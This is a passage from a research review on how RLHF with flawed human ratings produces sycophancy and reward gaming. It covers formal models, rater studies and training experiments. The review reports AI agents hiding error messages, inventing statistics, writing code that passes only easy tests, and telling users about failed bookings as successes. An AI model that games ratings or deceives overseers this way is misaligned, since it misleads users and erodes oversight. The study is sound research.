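This correction is the smallest in the sense that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the original model, the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the one that ordinary RLHF would have produced. Training can still favour a clear correction over a muddled one, because both keep their original scores.

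The penalty keeps sycophancy from rising but doesn't remove what was already there. In the example, a penalty of 2 would reduce agreement to about 8 per cent at $\beta=1$, but it would also move the policy further from the ordinary result than the no-rise condition requires.

To apply the formula, a developer also has to know which users hold false beliefs. If the developer shares the raters' misconception, nobody will penalise agreement with it. Penalising agreement on every prompt would avoid this problem but would make the model less likely to agree with users who are right.

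Agreement is also difficult to recognise because users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse that belief by presenting facts selectively. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to exploit systematic mistakes in the program that detects agreement, which would recreate the original problem. They prove that their penalty is minimal but don't test it in training, though other researchers have tested simpler agreement penalties.

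### Reward gaps in public reward models

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues scored answers to questions that contained a user's opinion. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think so but aren't sure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 using public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

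Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The measurement may partly reflect style, because the comparison didn't control for tone or length, and some reward models may score an encouraging or assertive tone higher whatever the content. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by instructing the generating model either to support the user and never admit that the user could be wrong, or to put factual accuracy first. At least one prompt also contained no false belief to correct, since the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue. Developers of deployed assistants often use much larger reward models, which could behave differently.

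In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the gaps predict behaviour. They divided the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-$N$ to a separate model that had not yet gone through RLHF. As $N$ increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest, where best-of-$N$ made the model more truthful.

This result supports the prediction about direction, and the support isn't trivial because the gaps came from answers that other models wrote on request. But the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers, so the test shows that the gap carries over from one set of answers to another, not that training has the predicted effect. The researchers also found that the model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before. That comparison does involve training, but it covers only one pair of models.

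### Raters who see only part of what happens

The raters in that theory read the whole answer and misjudge it. When an assistant acts on a computer, raters may not see everything it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this situation. An agent's work passes through a sequence of states $s$ with a true value $G(s)$. The rater sees only a record $O(s)$, such as a log, and forms a belief $B$ about what may have happened. The score is then the average value under that belief:

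$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s').$$

Ordinary RLHF treats these scores as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the agent to maximise apparent value.

For any policy, apparent value minus true value equals the average amount by which raters overestimate its work minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. If one policy has the highest true value, another has the highest apparent value, and neither is best by both measures, then the second has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the first. The difference between its two values is therefore larger, so on average raters must overestimate its work more, underestimate it less, or both.

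Lang and colleagues name the two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, a policy's apparent value rises and raters overestimate its true value more. In overjustification, raters underestimate the policy's true value less, but that value falls. They prove that at least one must occur in such a case if the same events always produce the same record.

Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs graphics software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 points, a visible failure −5, and leaving the computer alone 0. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't know that something needs repair. The installation succeeds 80 per cent of the time. When the log contains no message about the software, the rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance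 that it didn't try, so the rater gives the blank log a score of −0.6.

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and leaves errors visible | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Installs and suppresses errors | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Doesn't install | 0 | −0.6 |

The agent that suppresses errors gets the highest score, although the user would be better off with the one that leaves them visible. The rater knows that agents sometimes hide failures, but isn't suspicious enough. With these numbers, hiding errors scores higher unless the rater thinks the probability that a blank log means a hidden failure is above five sixths. In simulations of their own version, Lang and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

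Overjustification can happen when the default log is silent after a success. Suppose an agent installs a software package that is worth 5 points to the user. It can also print a long report that the user would rather not read, which reduces the value to the user by 1 point. If the rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a successful installation or no attempt, the agent scores 2.5 without the report and 4 with it. The agent therefore learns to print the report, and the user loses a point. A caring policy would install the package without printing the report and score lower because the rater doubts that it did the work.

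More trust from the rater wouldn't solve the problem. Once the rater is more than 80 per cent confident that silence means success, silence scores higher than the report. But an agent that skips the installation also leaves a silent log and never produces an error message, so if installations sometimes fail, skipping the work looks better than attempting it with the default log. In four settings that Lang and colleagues tested, two for each kind of task, ordinary RLHF never chose the best action.

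The same model covers delayed consequences. A person who scores a crash diet on the first afternoon sees only the beginning of the sequence, so their score depends on how likely they think the weight is to return.

### When the developer knows what raters believe

In principle, a developer could correct the scores by accounting for what raters infer from incomplete records. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes works. In the example with the long report, a developer who knew exactly how raters interpret a silent log could work out the true value of every outcome, up to a constant that doesn't affect the agent's choices.

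In the example with suppressed errors, even this knowledge isn't enough. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the raters' choices determine only an average of the two outcomes' values. A reward that valued success with errors suppressed very highly, and ordinary success correspondingly less, would fit the choices equally well. An agent trained on that reward would still hide errors. More comparisons wouldn't help, because raters still couldn't tell the two outcomes apart.

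Lang and colleagues tried the corrected method in the same four settings, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew. The method chose the best action in three settings, but they attribute one of these successes to luck because the scores in that setting left the true values ambiguous. They also prove that, where no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the raters' beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

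Real developers would find the method hard to apply, because people interpret the same record differently and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them, or letting raters question the agent, though questioning works only if raters can rely on the answers.

### Strong optimisation of a flawed score

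Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether pursuing a flawed score hard enough must eventually destroy everything of value. They write the score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is error, and prove for RLHF that the answer depends on how common extreme errors are. Their theorems are similar to those a commenter cited in response to *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*.

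An error is light-tailed if the probability of large values falls at least exponentially, as it does on a bell curve. Suppose an answer's score is its true value plus an error, and the two follow independent bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 10 points above average then has, on average, 5 points of extra value and 5 points of error, so choosing answers with higher scores keeps increasing their expected true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty increases expected value without limit if value has no upper limit and value and error are independent and light-tailed.

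An error has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ points is $1/x^2$, while value still follows a bell curve. An error above 100 points occurs about once in 10,000 answers, but an answer practically never has even 20 points of extra value. When an answer scores 100, almost all of that score is therefore error, and its true value is about average. This outcome is called catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

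A KL penalty doesn't rule this out. With the same error distribution, the original model gives an answer with an error above a million points once in a trillion times. A policy could behave like the original except for giving such an answer once in 100,000 times. Its average score would rise by at least 10 points without it becoming more useful, yet its KL divergence from the original would be less than 0.0002. Training might not find this policy, since others also score highly. Capping the score would prevent the problem.

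Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. The best example was so improbable that giving it once in a hundred answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 to raise the average score by roughly 0.02 points. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and future reward models may differ.

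The optimistic result also requires value and error to be independent, which they aren't when rater mistakes are predictable. On the 100 misconception questions in the thousand-question example, a true answer has a value of 1 and an approval of 0, so its error is −1, while a false answer has a value of 0 and an approval of 1, so its error is +1. Value therefore completely determines error. Approval also has an upper limit, which rules out a heavy tail, but the policy with the highest score still gives no true answers to these questions.

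The commenter on the dialogue who disputed independence gave a more general reason, that the error is calculated from the true value. The commenter who had cited the theorems conceded that independence was an extremely strong assumption but defended the division into value and error. In this view, the error consists of things people value that the score omits and ways of tricking the rater that the score includes. Useful theorems might still hold under weaker assumptions. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that independence "seems to be violated in practice".

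Their theorem disproves the claim that strongly optimising any flawed score must destroy value, but it gives little reassurance about an assistant whose raters regularly prefer a particular kind of bad answer.

### Beliefs, habits and aims

All these models place the error in the feedback, whereas *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) places it in the learner's understanding of the feedback. The paper adapts a theory from economics in which an agent chooses whatever looks best under its model of the world. Its choices determine what feedback it sees, and it keeps whichever world model fits that feedback best. If every world model available to the agent fails to distinguish agreement from correctness, it may settle on agreeing with users, because the feedback it then receives never reveals the difference. It may also keep alternating between agreeing with users and correcting them.

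Xu and colleagues tested six families of language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and report that the boundaries between safe and unsafe behaviour matched their predictions. They conclude that developers should design a model's beliefs as well as its rewards. But their theory assumes that language models have the kind of beliefs and preferences it describes. The results don't confirm this assumption, because a learned habit could produce the same pattern.

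If the theory is right, a sycophantic model might be trying to give correct answers and treating approval as evidence that it has succeeded. Deceptive inflation doesn't imply a particular motive either. Under Lang and colleagues' definition, a policy must make raters overestimate it more and score higher as a result, but it need not intend to mislead anyone. An agent that had learned only that suppressing errors earns reward would meet the definition.

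The formula for sycophancy likewise predicts how often a model agrees, but not why it agrees. It also treats each prompt separately, so rewarding a model for agreeing that muscle turns into fat changes only its answer to that question. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so agreement that raters reward on one topic may spread to others, and the formula can't predict how far.

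## Studies of what people approve of and how it differs from what is true or good for them

The formal models assume a given bias in the raters and work out how it affects the trained model. How much that bias matters in practice depends on how often people prefer a worse answer and whether a model could predict when they will. Researchers have looked for such mistakes in annotators' recorded choices and, more recently, in experiments that follow users after they talk to a chatbot.

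### Agreement, confidence and detail

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's opinions. Using only these features, a simple statistical model correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices in 71.3 per cent of new comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a few short rules describe much of what raters do, although the model predicted their choices in general, not just their mistakes.

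Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters would choose, but no feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, other things being equal. A preference of 56 per cent corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24, close to the slight bias that does little damage under weak optimisation. The crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers, which offset at least some of the advantage a false answer gained by agreeing with the user.

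For a harder test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed it. One reply explained the mistake and the other argued persuasively that the user was right. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The false replies were unusually convincing because the team had generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The test therefore shows what raters might face from a very persuasive model, but it doesn't measure how often they make mistakes in ordinary work.

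The team ranked the misconceptions by how likely Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, rated each to be true. The hardest were the ones the model itself was most likely to get wrong, so they are poor cases for distinguishing a caring policy from an approval-seeking one.

Tone also affects whether raters notice errors. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors generally, and missed more when the text was assertive. They also thought the unsure texts contained more factual errors than texts written without instructions about tone, but the researchers found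 fewer in the unsure texts.

A model can sound confident on any subject, so it could exploit this error without knowing which facts a rater has wrong. Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68. Part of that correlation may be legitimate, since good answers may also sound more confident. The researchers' own labels are also an imperfect standard, because the labelers had designed the experiment.

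Some superficial preferences lead raters toward more accurate texts. Complex language had a correlation of 0.53 with rated quality, and the researchers found that complex texts contained fewer factual errors. Length is a less reliable guide, because the unsure texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. A rater who prefers fuller answers may therefore be choosing more errors along with more information.

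Even when Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers directly about errors, their general impression of a text affected their answers. Some texts answered a different question from the one asked. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant but also rated them as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. In their overall scores, other raters penalised refusals far more than factual errors. A model trained on such scores would be penalised more for declining to answer than for answering wrongly.

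### The effect depends on whom developers ask

These studies leave open whether raters reward agreement when the user is right or when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena records votes by members of the public who compare answers in their own conversations. Community Alignment records choices by annotators in five countries and was designed to capture different values.

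An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The researchers then took the percentage of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable answer and subtracted the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one. A positive number means raters chose the more agreeable answer more often.

| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
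|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, raters chose it about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was harmless, because raters often favoured agreement with users who were right. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the chosen answers were only slightly more likely than the rejected ones to agree inappropriately, and in Community Alignment the two hardly differed.

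The 23.4-point margin in Chatbot Arena is the clearest exception. It concerns invalid claims about morals and relationships, where agreement is most likely to harm someone. The voters are the users themselves, so the margin fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues about users who rate their own conversations. But on contested facts, Chatbot Arena voters didn't favour agreement more than HH-RLHF crowdworkers did. The datasets also differ in topics, instructions and models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of users rating their own conversations.

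The importance of the claim doesn't have a consistent effect either. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Models trained on different populations' choices could therefore learn different rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward, even if every rater was right to prefer agreement with those claims.

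The grader could have introduced its own errors. It matched the majority label of three of the researchers on 92 per cent of 299 examples, and two other AI graders produced results in the same overall direction. But at that rate of disagreement with people, a margin of one or two points is too small to interpret with much confidence.

### Biases that AI raters inherit or acquire

Sharma and colleagues gave the same misconceptions to the reward model used for Claude 2, which had learned to score helpfulness from human comparisons. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction for 95 per cent of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The bare and explained corrections were equally true, so explanation and detail raised the score considerably.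 The 95 per cent figure probably overstates the reward model's usual error rate, because the falsehoods were chosen for their high scores from a similar reward model.

Using this reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers could still make an assistant more truthful, since the assistant then agreed less with users' wrong answers and repeated fewer of their mistakes. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to their tastes. It was already sycophantic before this training began, so scores were not the only cause.

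An AI rater can also acquire a bias from its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with 3,602 values that other researchers had found in real conversations with AI, and searched for 20 that would lead an AI judge to favour sycophantic answers. The values they found included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. An AI judge can turn such a value into grading criteria that reward deferring to the user or softening a necessary correction.

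The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can encourage sycophancy, not that rubrics usually do. The bias is at least visible in a rubric's written criteria, whereas a reward model trained on human choices has no such text to inspect.

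### Advice that people rate highly

Annotation studies compare people's choices with the truth, but a user can also approve of an answer that changes their behaviour for the worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. They first tested 11 models available in 2025, which endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

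The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that endorsed or disapproved of the writer's conduct. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated how much they were in the right, how willing they were to repair the relationship, and how good the advice was, mostly on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement compared with disapproval, in scale points.

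| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair | Rated quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with the reply's tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, with the stated author varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the endorsing model more and said they were about 13 per cent more likely to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dilemma, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply and 50 per cent after an endorsing one. Endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.

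People thought less of the reply when told that an AI had written it, but this did not reduce its influence on their judgement. A warm tone did not significantly change how they rated the reply's quality or judged their own conduct. The reply's endorsement of their conduct produced the extra approval and also made them less willing to apologise.

In the experiments with imagined conflicts, the endorsing reply contradicted the judgment of most of the Reddit community, which is some independent reason to call it bad advice. The live chats have no such standard, because nobody else had judged the participants' real conflicts. According to an earlier version of the paper under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever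 the user described. Some participants may therefore have been right to resist the disapproving chatbot and rate it lower.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so they can't show how much of the difference came from praise and how much from blame. The team found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants predictably rewarded endorsement more and reported worse intentions on the same occasion, but the researchers didn't observe whether anyone later apologised to the real person or returned to the chatbot.

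### Weeks of conversation

Longer trials can compare an early rating with a later one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 adults representative of the British population. Each participant talked with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship, and assigned participants to them at random. Eighty-nine per cent of participants completed the study.

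In the first conversation, participants rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal, relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the formal ones. A developer who used only first impressions would overestimate how much people would enjoy the warm versions after a month. Rewards based on later ratings would still have favored the warm versions, but by less.

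Participants stayed attached to the AI even as they enjoyed it less. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and the difference grew over the month. About 23 per cent of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one would lead one more person to show this pattern.

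The warm versions did not detectably improve well-being. After a month, the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out large average benefits or harms in a general population that talked to the model for a few minutes a day, but not serious harm to a few vulnerable people or to those who use a companion for hours.

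Ratings of helpfulness tracked this result much better than ratings of enjoyment. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions only 0.22 points more helpful, a difference indistinguishable from zero, and these ratings stayed stable over the month. The warmest version also put people off, and they preferred a moderate one. Users could tell a pleasant manner from a useful one when researchers asked about each separately. Asking about quality is only a limited safeguard, though, since participants in the advice experiments rated replies that endorsed their conduct as higher in quality.

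The results of a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI are less clear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time using the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the four weeks, socialised less and depended on it more.

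People chose how long to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so changes over the month are hard to interpret. On average, participants spent 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. A developer who treated time spent as a sign of approval would choose the engaging voice. At equal usage, people with the engaging voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, so in this case the more attractive product wasn't clearly worse for them. But the type of chatbot affected how long people used it, so adjusting for usage weakens the protection that random assignment gives.

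Trials of companion chatbots with a separate control group also give mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. Chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one and two weeks, but the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships.

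In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session, and were significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. Loneliness was measured right after each conversation, so these results don't conflict with the longer trials, which found no lasting change. Participants also underestimated how much the chatbot would reduce their loneliness. Raters who made the same mistake would undervalue answers that helped, and training on their ratings would favour too little companionship.

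### Errors that time or expertise would correct

Missed factual errors are the easiest kind of rater error to reduce. By checking more carefully, Hosking and colleagues found many of the errors that crowdworkers had overlooked, and Sharma and colleagues deliberately gave their raters no internet access. In the programming task by Wen and colleagues, the ten-minute limit led raters to miss errors that they could have caught with more time. If developers pay for more checking, a model has fewer such errors to exploit.

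More time would not remove all of these errors. Hosking and colleagues expect that precise instructions, several worked examples and trained annotators would only partly reduce the influence of a general first impression. Their study compares crowdworkers with the researchers, not careful experts with an independent standard, so it doesn't measure how much of that influence would remain. Sharma and colleagues showed the misconceptions only to non-experts. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about which errors knowledgeable, unhurried raters would still make.

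Even an expert who read carefully would probably miss delayed effects. The text of a participant's first conversation with a warm AI model would not show that the participant would enjoy the twentieth much less. An expert who knew the results of a month-long trial could predict the average decline, but not whether a particular person would become attached. In a personal conflict, the expert would also have only the user's side, but a careful rater could still notice that an assistant had declared the user blameless without asking about the other person.

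As with the crash diet, the two policies would lead to different choices only if the model predicted these effects better than the rater did. The model might have learned the results of such trials from its training text, or it might see more of the user's history than the rater does.

### Who decides what is good for a user

Some differences between raters are not errors. Two people can agree on every fact of a family quarrel and still disagree about whether loyalty or independence matters more. For this reason, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave their grader separate labels for claims about faith or values and for personal experiences nobody else can check. On contested moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 19.6 points and Community Alignment annotators by 3.3, but we can't tell from these figures which group had better judgement.

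Cheng and colleagues used the Reddit community as their standard, and found similar results when paid crowdworkers judged the posts instead. A majority can still be wrong about a stranger's life, and both groups mostly reflect American norms. In a footnote to the 2025 version, they say that they don't aim to define ideal model behaviour, because it will vary between people, situations and cultures. Their main outcome also includes someone else's interests, since apologising may be good for the other person and for the relationship without being best for the user, for instance if the user would be better off leaving.

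Letting users judge later, when they know how things turned out, would leave the decision with them. This would work well for a crash diet or a program that fails, but less well when the product has changed what the user wants. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking model increased people's intention to seek AI companionship by almost 6 points on a 100-point scale, while a single conversation had no effect when measured a month later. These people may have discovered something they value, or the product may have created a demand for itself, and asking them again would not show which had happened.

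Questionnaires about loneliness and mood are a check that doesn't depend on approval of the product, but they measure only part of a good life. Someone could reasonably enjoy a companion that leaves their loneliness score unchanged, just as people enjoy novels. So a rater who prefers the warm version may not be mistaken about welfare.

Approval is most clearly mistaken when the user would withdraw it after learning a relevant fact, such as that a quoted statistic is false or that a program crashes on ordinary input. This test leaves matters of taste and value to the user, and developers can apply it without a complete theory of welfare. It is harder to apply to the advice experiments. Cheng and colleagues told the live-chat participants that the chatbot's stance had been assigned and was not a real judgement of their conduct, but only after collecting their ratings. They suggest that people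 might like sycophantic advice less once they recognise it, just as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

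## Experiments that train models on feedback that misses errors, harms or later effects

Studies of raters show which answers people approve of, but researchers must train a model to see what it learns from that approval. Three groups have trained models on feedback with systematic errors. Wen and colleagues used tasks in which people miss errors because they have only a few minutes to check. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated users who reward harmful advice or can't see that an assistant has failed. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated shoppers who rate an assistant before they learn whether they bought the right product.

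| | Wen and colleagues | Williams and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the trained models | 7 billion parameters | 2 to 27 billion | 7 and 8 billion |
| Source of the training scores | Reward models fitted to people's judgements, or two easy tests | AI models playing users | An AI model playing shoppers |
| What the scores leave out | Errors that take time to find | Harm that the user welcomes or can't see | Whether the purchase turns out well |
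| People who judged the trained models | 45 | None | 200 |

### Errors that a short check misses

In the question-answering task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs. Both models first learned by imitating examples, and Wen and colleagues then trained them with reinforcement learning.

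The researchers tried two reward models for question answering. One imitated people who had judged such arguments without a time limit, and the other imitated Chatbot Arena voters. The researchers didn't deliberately introduce errors into either model. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they based the reward on the two easiest tests for each problem. Students in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, writing 2.4 simple tests on average. The two-test reward correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one student's verdicts and another's.

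Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students judged the programs, which they could run, within the ten-minute limit. The researchers screened out careless applicants and paid more for correct verdicts. Evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

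Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in all three cases. In the table, the error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
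| Questions, reward from judgements of such arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

If correctness had stayed exactly constant, these figures would also show which outputs received the extra approval. Approving one more wrong output raises the error rate as much as it raises approval, while approving one more right output lowers the error rate. For programs, approval and error rose by almost the same amount, so practically all the extra approval would have gone to wrong programs. In the first row, error rose much more than approval, so evaluators would have approved about 11 more wrong answers and about 5 fewer right ones per hundred outputs.

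The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training (558 seconds against 540), so their extra errors didn't come from trying less hard. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators made more errors after training, depending on the task and reward, which means a few gullible people didn't produce the result.

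### How the answers became harder to check

Before reinforcement learning, the question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other partway through its argument, which made its mistake easy to spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their errors about cause and effect were subtler. It also quoted the passage selectively and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics.

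The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, but it passed every test the evaluator tried, and its tangled layout kept the evaluator from following the code. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but its clear structure made the fault easy to find.

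Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests that people write. A simpler explanation is that a program that passes two easy tests will often pass other easy tests too. The reward depended only on whether the program passed the tests, so it can't have favoured unreadable code directly. The tangled layout was probably a side effect of training, though it misled evaluators as much as a deliberate trick would have.

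A right program also passes the two easy tests, so the programming reward never scored a wrong program above a right one. It only failed to penalise programs that passed those tests but broke on harder input. When the model couldn't solve a problem, a program that passed the easy tests earned more than one that failed them, and an admission of failure earned nothing. This resembles the suppressed error messages in Lang and colleagues' model. In question answering, the reward models scored the argument as well as the choice of answer, so they could score a persuasive wrong answer above a poorly argued right one.

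To check that the flawed rewards caused the change, the researchers also trained models on the true (oracle) reward. On 160 of the original 250 questions, correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than under the flawed rewards. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. For question answering, the comparison isolates the effect of the raters' mistakes less well, because the true reward ignored the argument and so also removed the pressure to be persuasive. Evaluators often found the resulting explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure.

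The question-answering result has another weakness. The paper's summary of its training data lists the question and answer options as the model's input, but not the passage. If the model never saw the passage, it could do little more than guess. A policy that cared about users would have had to guess too, though it could have told them it was guessing. But some answers quoted the passage, which suggests that the model saw at least part of it. This problem doesn't affect the programming result.

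The researchers also tried to detect flawed programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had scored 99.3, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. It did little better than chance on the model trained with the two-test reward. That model may not have represented its programs as wrong, or the method may respond to planted triggers rather than dishonesty. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a detector that works on planted misbehaviour can fail on behaviour that ordinary training produces.

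### Users who reward harmful answers

Developers can also train on ratings from users, such as a thumbs up or down. Williams and colleagues simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. An AI model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, trained the assistant on both, and repeated the process with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

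They chose four settings in which a harmful reply might please the user. The table shows the average rating before and after training.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Bookings | Good news about a booking that has failed, because the user can't see the error | 2.9 | 8.3 |
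| Advice about an action | A harmful step that feels good at first, such as skipping medicine | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Political questions | Agreement with an opinion that the question implies | 6.8 | 9.6 |

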